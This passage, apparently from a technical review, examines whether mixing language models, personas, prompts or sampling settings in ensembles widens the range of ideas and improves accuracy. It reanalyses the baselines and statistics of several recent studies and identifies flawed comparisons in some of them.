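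Yet the models agreed more than chance would predict on 93 of the 100 requests. The two results are compatible. In an invented example, two models each compare time to a river in 80% of their answers. In the other 20%, one always compares it to a thief and the other to a weaver. The best possible guess about which model wrote a single answer is right 60% of the time. With 20 answers from the same model, the best guess is right more than 99% of the time, because at least one answer will almost certainly mention the thief or the weaver. The models are therefore easy to tell apart, even though they use the same idea in 80% of their answers and produce only three ideas between them.

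The models overlapped more on narrow requests than on broad ones. Wigler and Tsfasman measured the overlap between ranked lists on a scale from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.24 for narrow requests, such as paraphrasing a sentence, and 0.03 for the broadest ones, which was barely above chance. The exact values depend on how finely the software grouped the concepts, but they suggest that on broad questions, models share their first ideas more than their later ones.

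Giving every model the same persona increased their agreement on 82 of the 100 requests. Mixing models for variety therefore works better without a shared persona.

### The range of factual claims

Coverage also matters for factual answers. Two accurate accounts of a country's history can select different events, and a reader who only ever sees one selection misses the rest. In *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2025), Dustin Wright and colleagues asked 27 models about 155 topics connected with 12 countries, using 200 phrasings of the request taken from real chats. They then compared the range of distinct claims in the answers.

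Newer models tended to make more varied claims than older ones, but nearly all the models covered a narrower range than a basic web search. Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. Retrieval, which supplies a model with documents to use in its answer, widened the range, though by different amounts for different countries. Country-specific claims matched the English edition of Wikipedia better than the edition in the local language.

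The effect of model size is hard to interpret, because inventing facts also increases the number of distinct claims a model makes. Smaller models usually know less, so some of their extra variety may be error. Retrieval is a more promising source of useful variety, since it brings in material the model might not otherwise have used. Giving ensemble members documents from different sources or languages could widen coverage more than adding another large model.

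### Simulated opinions

Researchers who use language models in place of survey respondents need answers that reflect the range of views in the population, but early tests found far too little variation. In a 2024 paper, Peter Park, Philipp Schoenegger and Chongyang Zhu tried to repeat 14 psychology studies with GPT-3.5 in place of human participants. They couldn't analyse six of the studies because separate runs gave almost identical answers, even to questions about politics and morality. In a follow-up, the most common answer stayed the same when they changed the demographic details in the prompt.

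The order of the options sometimes affected the answers more than the supposed respondent did. GPT-3.5 identified as politically conservative in 99.6% of runs with the options in one order, and as liberal in 99.3% with the order reversed. Mixing the two orders would make the sample look evenly split, but that split would not measure people's politics.

Shibani Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models' answers with American survey data. One OpenAI model gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Prompting models to answer as members of a particular group brought their answers somewhat closer to that group's but didn't remove the mismatch.

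These models are several years old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones, but the underlying problem doesn't depend on the model. Ten models that each always give one opinion could produce a 70:30 split, though the split would reflect which models someone picked. More variety helps only if the proportions, and the links between opinions and groups, move closer to those in real survey data.

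### Ways to widen the answers

Several methods widen the range of answers without adding another model. The table compares their main results.

| Method | Effect on variety | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompts (Schaeffer and colleagues) | Much wider spread of embeddings; no clear rise in the number of ideas | None on quality |
| Sets of very different personas (Moon and colleagues) | Response diversity up 79% over the plain task | Originality, creativity and validity, scored automatically |
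| Self-chosen persona with a high temperature (Fu and colleagues) | Similarity within a model down from about 0.85 to 0.65 | Coherence, scored by GPT-4o-mini |
| Several answers with probabilities (Zhang, Yu and colleagues) | Diversity 1.6 to 2.1 times as high in creative writing | Quality, factual accuracy and safety |

The rewording experiment shows why spread in the embeddings alone is weak evidence of varied ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, and in one version told them to write as a poet known for startling images. With that instruction, the number of independent directions in the embeddings rose from 44 to 120, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The most common idea became less dominant, but the labelling model also failed to classify about twice as many responses, so the ideas were harder to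 count.

*Breaking Homogeneity* (Moon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) embeds persona descriptions and compares two aims for choosing a set of personas from a pool. *Coverage* means that most of the pool is close to at least one chosen persona. *Dispersion* means that the two closest chosen personas are as far apart as possible. If most personas in the pool are near the middle of a line, coverage picks points near the middle and dispersion picks the two ends.

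The most varied set came from a method that repeatedly rewrote personas to make each one less like the others. Gemma-4-31B then used the personas to suggest unusual uses for everyday objects. Diversity increased, originality rose by 26% and overall creativity by 14%, and 98.5% of the suggestions were valid. Another language model, Qwen3.6-27B, gave the scores, and its criteria for creativity may be similar to Gemma's.

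That method works much better for novelty than for representation. Only 0.2% of the original pool was close to one of its chosen personas, compared with 90% when personas were chosen for coverage. Such extreme personas may help with brainstorming, but a simulated survey that used them would leave out almost everyone.

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Hivemind*, had the model invent its own persona. They then sampled its answer in an unusual way, removing unlikely tokens at a temperature of 1 before raising the temperature to 4 or more. In the earlier example of three tokens with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, a nucleus cut-off of 0.9 removes the third, and a temperature of 4 then changes the other two to 0.56 and 0.44. Raising the temperature before the cut-off would have kept the third token and given it a 23% chance. At a temperature of 32, the two remaining tokens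 have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, close to their values at 4, which fits the finding that temperatures above 4 added little for most models.

On five models of up to about 14 billion parameters, combining the persona with the sampling method brought average similarity below 0.7, which neither did alone. Coherence averaged around 7 out of 10 at the highest temperature and above 7.5 at a temperature of 4. Fu and colleagues didn't count ideas or ask people to rate the answers. A model answering as a lighthouse keeper may mention the sea more often, which would lower similarity without adding an idea.

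*Verbalized Sampling*, by Jiayi Zhang, Simon Yu and colleagues (2025), prompts a model for several answers at once, each with a probability, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. A model asked for one joke usually gives the most familiar one, but five near-identical jokes would be an odd response to a request for five. The model can also avoid repeating itself because the earlier jokes are in its context. It generates the probabilities as text too, so they may not match how often it would produce each joke or how often people would tell it.

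Other experiments support asking a model for more than one answer. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, 132 of the 750 responses to the plain request for a time metaphor gave several without being asked. Of the 37 things the models compared time to, 26 appeared only in those lists. When Wigler and Tsfasman told models to go beyond their first instincts, more than half the concepts were new on 65 of the 100 requests. A single model evidently has more ideas than its first answers show, so a fair test of a mixed ensemble should compare it with one model asked for an equally long list.

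There is much less evidence that people benefit from the extra variety. Wigler and Tsfasman asked 25 people to choose among ideas for 12 of the requests, without telling them where each idea came from. The participants picked ideas produced with personas about as often as they would have by chance. This was a small test of preference, and it didn't measure whether a wider choice would have helped anyone write a better slogan or make a better decision.

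## The sources compared directly

Five studies compare two or more sources of disagreement on questions with right answers, and their conclusions conflict. One reports that two varied members match sixteen identical ones, another that rewording a question works better than mixing models, and a third that the choice of model matters far more than any mixture of prompts. Much of the conflict comes from the studies' different baselines.

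### What a fair comparison holds fixed

| Hold fixed | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Number of answers, or total cost | An ensemble wins because it has more votes |
| Members' average accuracy | A better prompt or model looks like a benefit of variety |
| Aggregator | A better way of combining answers looks like a benefit of variety |
| Baseline: the best member, with as many samples as the ensemble | An ensemble beats a typical member, or a single answer, and loses to the best member's own vote |
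| Answer format, answer extraction and context limit | Recovering unreadable answers looks like better reasoning |

Swapping one model for another changes member accuracy unless the two models are equally accurate. A study can still report each member's accuracy on a single answer and on a vote among several of its own answers.

Methods that generate the same number of answers can also require different amounts of computation. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared three-member debates over three rounds with votes on nine independent answers. Both methods produced about the same amount of text, but debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total because members reread each other's answers every round.

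Context limits belong in the table because they distorted the comparison of debate and voting in the same study. Some debates exceeded the amount of text that the software let a model process at once, and five models that reason at length then returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. Debate appeared to score 1.84 points below voting, but rerunning the affected tests with a higher limit cut the difference to 0.06 points.

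### Two varied members against sixteen identical ones

Yang and colleagues, who proposed the effective channel count K*, built ensembles of 2 to 16 members from Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They tested four levels of variety on seven benchmarks. These are the results for voting:

| Ensemble | Members needed to match sixteen identical ones | Accuracy at that size | Best accuracy at any size |
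|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 16 | 65.3% | 65.5% |
| One model, different personas | 8 | 65.4% | 66.0% |
| Different models, one prompt | 4 | 67.3% | 71.5% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 67.7% | 76.9% |

The first two rows are averages over the three models, so the comparison is between the mixtures and a typical model, not the best one. One of the paper's main figures makes the same comparison. Suppose the three models score 75%, 65% and 56% when each votes with itself. Their average is 65.3%, so a mixture that scores 71.5% would beat the average by about six points but fall 3.5 points short of the best model.

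The headline about two members has a further problem, because a vote between two members usually can't benefit from disagreement. Let their accuracies be p₁ and p₂, and suppose that when they disagree, the software picks the first member's answer with probability w, whatever the answers are. The vote is right when both are right, on a share w of the questions that only the first gets right, and on a share 1 − w of those that only the second gets right. Adding these up gives

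accuracy = w p₁ + (1 − w) p₂

The formula no longer includes the amount of disagreement, and the result can't exceed the better member's accuracy. Under such a rule, two varied members can score 67.7% only if at least one of them is that accurate alone. When the two members are chosen from three models, the score also depends on which model is left out. The formula need not hold for a tie-break that uses confidence, or for debate, where members may change their answers. Two varied members scored 67.9% in debate, against 65.5% for sixteen identical ones.

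The larger ensembles are better evidence because a vote among many members can use disagreement. In these ensembles, personas raised the best accuracy by half a point when every member used the same model and by more than five points when the models were mixed. It isn't clear why personas helped so much more with mixed models.

A separate comparison of ensembles with and without personas reports an average gain of 7.5 points for sixteen voters, but the seven benchmark results it is based on average only 4.6. On GSM8K, a single member scored 50.8% and a vote between two members without personas scored 86.5%. By the formula above, voting alone can't explain that increase, so the members, prompts or answer extraction probably differed.

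Unreadable answers may explain the most dramatic result with personas. On four-option logic questions, where guessing would score 25%, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini scored between 0% and 6% without personas and between 35% and 55% with them. A model that scores near zero is more likely to have failed to give its answers in the expected form than to have reasoned that badly.

Yang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for variety. If each independent line of evidence reveals any missing piece of information with probability α, then at most (1 − α)ᴷ of the original uncertainty remains after K lines. With α = 0.3, four lines leave at most 24%. In this model, no evidence is misleading, and the bound applies to what an ideal reader could learn from the outputs, not to the result of a vote.

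### Reworded questions against mixed models

Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, had GPT-3.5 write three interpretations of each yes-or-no question. They then compared one model voting across the three interpretations with three models voting on one interpretation. They tested three models from OpenAI's GPT series and three Llama models.

The paper concludes that rewording works better than mixing. With the GPT models, rewording ensembles scored 1.35 points below their best member on average, and mixed ensembles scored 3.73 points below. With the Llama models, rewording ensembles scored 11.12 points above their best member, and mixed ensembles scored 10.53 points below.

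Those differences don't share a baseline. A mixed GPT ensemble has to beat GPT-4 on most of the data, while three rewordings answered by GPT-3.5 only have to beat GPT-3.5. The next table compares the votes' accuracy instead. Its last column averages the published scores over the three models in each family.

| Dataset and family | Vote of three models | Rewording, best model | Rewording, average model |
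|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT | 77.3% | 77.9% | 72.3% |
| PubMedQA, GPT | 92.8% | 99.8% | 86.7% |
| StrategyQA, GPT | 68.0% | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| BoolQ, Llama | 51.2% | 61.4% | 50.1% |
| PubMedQA, Llama | 41.8% | 73.0% | 38.8% |
| StrategyQA, Llama | 54.2% | 55.5% | 53.6% |

In every row of the table, rewording the question beats mixing models if you already know which model to use, but loses if you pick a model at random. Someone who knows GPT-4 is the best model may not need either ensemble, because GPT-4 scored 80.4% on BoolQ and 74.9% on StrategyQA when asked the original question once, higher than every ensemble in the table on those datasets.

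The Llama results include vote scores that are impossibly high, because a vote can't return an answer that no member gave. Llama 2 got 9.4%, 8.0% and 9.7% of BoolQ right on the three rewordings. Even with no overlap between those right answers, they would cover only 27.1% of the questions, yet the vote scored 39.4%. On StrategyQA, the limit was 23.8% and the vote scored 53.8%. Single answers and votes must have been scored differently, which makes the 11-point gain unreliable.

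The highest GPT score is also suspicious. The instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.5 scored 42.0% on PubMedQA when asked directly and 99.1% with a single rewording. This increase came before any voting, so diversity among the ensemble's members can't have caused it.

### Fifty olympiad problems

The third study, *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026), comes from a competition that gave each ensemble five hours on one processor to solve 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b attempted each problem eight times, with access to Python, and a vote gave more weight to attempts in which the model was more confident.

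The baseline used one prompt for all eight attempts. In the mixtures, some attempts instead used prompts to try small cases, work backwards, or classify the problem and recall a standard technique.

| Attempts: original, small cases, backwards, classify | Temperature | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 39.3 on average over 21 runs |
| 5, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 40 |
| 3, 2, 2, 1 | 1.0 | 40 |
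| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.0 | 38 |
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 38 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.5 | 36 |

The mixtures' scores don't show a gain or establish harm, although Nitarach concludes that more diversity means worse performance. The baseline's standard deviation was 1.7 problems, and each mixture's score appears to come from one run. At the usual temperature, all three mixtures scored within one standard deviation of the baseline, two of them above it. Single runs can mislead, as when a prompt to write code first scored 41, then 38, then 34. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one problem would require about 45 runs of each set-up.

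The gap between models is much clearer. With the same eight attempts, the smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 31.0 over three runs, about eight problems fewer than the larger model. Giving it 32 attempts in the same five hours lowered the score to 26, because each attempt had less time. These results are a good reason to use the larger model, but they don't test a mixed ensemble, since no run combined the two.

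Nitarach explains the mixtures' failure by arguing that errors at temperature 1.0 are already uncorrelated. The evidence is a correlation computed separately for each problem. If v of N attempts are right, and p̂ = v/N, the estimate is

ρ̂ = [v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − p̂²] / [p̂(1 − p̂)]

All 19 estimates were negative, but the formula can't give any other result. With v/N in place of p̂, the top becomes

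v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − v²/N² = −v(N − v) / (N²(N − 1))

and the bottom becomes v(N − v)/N². Dividing one by the other leaves

ρ̂ = −1/(N − 1)

The number of right answers cancels out of the calculation, so each estimate depends only on the number of attempts. Eight attempts always give −0.143 and sixteen always give −0.067, and both values appear among the published estimates. The other published estimates match 3, 5, 7 and 11 attempts.

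The correlation that matters for a vote is measured across problems. Suppose seven of eight attempts are right on one problem and one of eight on another. The per-problem formula gives −0.143 for both. When the two problems are pooled, overall accuracy is 0.5 and two random attempts at the same problem are both right with probability 0.375, so the correlation is (0.375 − 0.25)/0.25 = 0.5. The olympiad errors could be strongly correlated in this sense, in which case a better mixture could still help.

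A better selector could also have raised the score. The competition's hosts estimated that gpt-oss-120b solves about 45.5 of the 50 problems at least once in 20 attempts, roughly six more than voting got right on average.

### Personas, temperatures and mixed models at equal budgets

Ferreira and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 23 open models of 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Their main test used copies of one model at a time:

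| Task | One answer | Vote on nine answers | Debate, three members | Debate with very different personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 90.6% | 91.5% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.0% | 91.2% | 88.5% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.8% | 76.5% | 75.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 80.6% | 78.3% | 73.9% |

Voting and debate gained about equally over one answer, except on CommonsenseQA, where voting did better. Adding personas lowered debate's accuracy on every task.

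To test whether the personas' variety caused that loss, they measured how similar 50 personas were in each model's internal representation, then formed eleven trios ranging from the most alike to the most different. The most alike trio did worst, scoring 4.3 points lower on GSM8K, 4.2 on MMLU and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA than debate without personas. From the most alike trio to the most different, accuracy was flat or rose slightly, with the clearest rise, 2.9 points, on MMLU.

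Ferreira and colleagues call this a "persona tax", meaning that any persona lowers accuracy and variety recovers some of the loss. The loss fits the earlier persona studies, but the recovery is less certain because each change in variety also changes which personas the members have. The most similar trio usually consisted of near-identical evaluators, each concerned with one metric, which may simply be a bad persona for answering questions. The drop in accuracy from individual personas varied by 21 points.

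They also spread the members' temperatures between 0.5 and 1.0 instead of using 1.0 for all. Votes changed by less than half a point on average. The spread lowers the average temperature, so it may have made the answers less varied overall, even though the members' settings differed more.

In the test of mixed models, 80 trios drawn from 19 models either debated for three rounds or voted on nine answers, three from each model. Voting averaged 89.4% and debate 88.4%. Weighting votes by each member's accuracy, p, widened voting's lead to 1.35 points. The usual log-odds weight, ln(p/(1 − p)), backfired on multiple-choice questions because it is negative for any member below 50% accuracy. With K options, the right weight is ln(p(K − 1)/(1 − p)), which gives a member that is 40% accurate on four options a weight of 0.69 instead of −0.41.

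This comparison changes only the aggregator, so it can't show whether mixing models helped. As evidence that mixing helps, Ferreira and colleagues cite 19 cases in which a debate among weak or middling models beat its best member by at least ten points, and votes that gained even more. But the best member answered only once in that comparison, and a weak model can gain far more than ten points by voting over its own repeated answers. Llama-3.2-3B rose from 17% to 45% on MMLU this way, and since 17% is below chance, many of its single answers were probably unreadable.

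Trios of only strong models averaged 93.2% over the four tasks by voting. The strongest of the 19 models, Qwen3.5-27B, averaged 93.5% by voting over its own answers. The comparison is rough, because choosing the best of 19 models by their scores on the test questions slightly inflates its figure, and some of the strong trios may not have included Qwen. Still, it gives no sign that mixing strong models beats using the best one.

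### Members that share notes on long tasks

In all these experiments, the members start with the same question and the same information. But on a long research task, even copies of one model soon have different information, because they search for different things and open different pages. *AgentFugue* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) adds a shared store of notes for such tasks. When a member has gathered a certain amount of text, a trained model summarises what that member has established and ruled out. Other members can read the summary and ask for details. At the end, the ensemble returns the most confident member's answer.

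On BrowseComp, a test that requires long web searches for short facts, one copy of Qwen3.5-35B scored 36.0%. Two copies under a coordinating model scored 44.5%, and two copies sharing notes scored 50.0%. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the scores were 56.2%, 59.0% and 71.2%. The copies in each ensemble are identical, so the gain doesn't require different models. Some of it may come from taking more steps, since the copies sharing notes could take up to 300 and the coordinated copies up to 250. The model that wrote the notes was also trained to write them.

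The notes helped in one case, where the question asked when a nineteenth-century Shanghai shop opened. One member had rejected six shops and recorded why, and another used that list to search in a new direction and found the right one, which opened in 1853. In a second case, a member chose a Texas prison building even though the notes it had read recorded that the building failed several of the question's conditions. The same notes also described the building as the only match for one rare clue.

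Hu and colleagues then started with Qwen and added DeepSeek-v4-Flash, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2.5. Accuracy rose faster than it did when they added copies of Qwen, and the weaker members gained most. But each added model was already stronger than Qwen. Alone, Qwen scores 36.0% on BrowseComp, DeepSeek 56.2%, GLM 43.5% and Kimi 60.6%, so adding the three models raises the average member's score by 13 points before the models share any notes. It would be fairer to compare the mixed group with four copies of Kimi than with eight copies of Qwen.

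These results use 100 questions and have no error bars. A setting unrelated to variety can matter as much as variety does. For example, reducing one memory limit from 64,000 to 32,000 tokens raised a two-member ensemble's score from 50% to 58%.

### How far the verdicts conflict

| Study and task | Aggregator | Difference in accuracy | Reported verdict | Verdict after checking the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
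| Yang and colleagues: short reasoning and knowledge questions | Vote, debate | Baseline averages three models | Variety beats size | Mixing beats a typical model; the best model is untested |
| Rosales and Miret: yes-or-no questions | Vote | GPT-4 is usually well ahead | Rewording beats mixing | True only for someone who knows which model to use |
| Nitarach: olympiad maths | Weighted vote | Most of the alternative prompts score lower alone | Prompt mixtures hurt | No detectable gain or harm |
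| Ferreira and colleagues: arithmetic and short questions | Vote, debate | Personas lower accuracy; models vary widely | Variety gives debate no edge | Voting is enough; mixing against the best model's own vote is mostly untested |
| Hu and colleagues: long research tasks | Shared notes, then the most confident answer | Every added model is stronger than the first | Copies and mixtures both help | Sharing notes probably helps; the effect of mixing is unclear |

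The accuracy gap explains most of the conflict. Mixing models compares well with using an average model but much less well with using the best one, as the Self-MoA and *M3MAD-Bench* experiments also found. Differences in task and aggregator explain much of the rest. On a short question, a second member can add only another answer to be counted in the vote, but on a long search it can find a page that no other member opened, and the others can use that page without accepting its answer.

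### Does the gain need the disagreement?

None of these comparisons shows whether disagreement causes an ensemble's gain or only accompanies it. An experimenter could test this by reducing disagreement while holding each member's accuracy constant and checking whether the gain disappears, or by increasing only disagreement and checking whether a gain appears.

Anyone with stored answers can work out on paper how reducing disagreement affects a vote. Three independent members that are each right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions reach 64.8% by majority vote. Replacing all three answers with a copy of one of them on a random half of the questions leaves each member 60% accurate but lowers the vote to 62.4%. Copying on every question lowers it to 60%, the same as a single member.

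The opposite can happen when the same questions are hard for the members. In the earlier shared-difficulty example, a vote of 25 members scored 50.9%. If every member copied the same sampled answer, the score would rise to 60%.

The copying test doesn't show whether ordinary sampling produces enough disagreement by itself. Testing that would require replacing the second model's answers with more samples from an equally accurate first model, which none of the five studies does.

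The Self-MoA experiments come closest to a causal test. Adding an equally accurate second model helped, but samples from the second model alone did slightly better than an even mixture of the two. The results for Ali's pairs are also consistent with a causal role, because pairs with more rescue questions tended to gain more, but these were not assigned at random.

Attempts to add only disagreement have mixed results:

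- In Ferreira and colleagues' persona experiment, choosing more different personas left disagreement among the first answers unchanged, although accuracy rose slightly on MMLU. Whatever caused that rise, it wasn't more initial disagreement.
- On ARC, a set of science questions, personas raised Yang and colleagues' K* from 1.20 to 1.35 and the vote's accuracy by only 0.2 points. The answers themselves may have disagreed no more than before.
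- Yu and colleagues' HotpotQA result with eight prompt templates is the nearest to a clean success, because the vote improved while the members stayed about as accurate as before. It is only one of their 60 combinations, though.

Evidence from reducing disagreement is weaker. Reducing the temperature to 0.5 lowered the score of Nitarach's baseline by 1.3 problems, which is within the noise and may reflect a change in the quality of each attempt. Abe and colleagues penalised diversity in large image classifiers, usually without hurting performance, but that training also changed the members' accuracy.

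A direct test would need two models of nearly equal accuracy and a few thousand questions. It would compare voting over, say, ten samples from each model alone with voting over a mixed set of five samples from each, using the same prompt and answer extraction throughout. If the mixed vote were more accurate than both single-model votes, the difference would measure the benefit of disagreement between models beyond that of disagreement between samples. Repeating the test with one model and two equally accurate prompts would measure the added benefit of varying personas or instructions.
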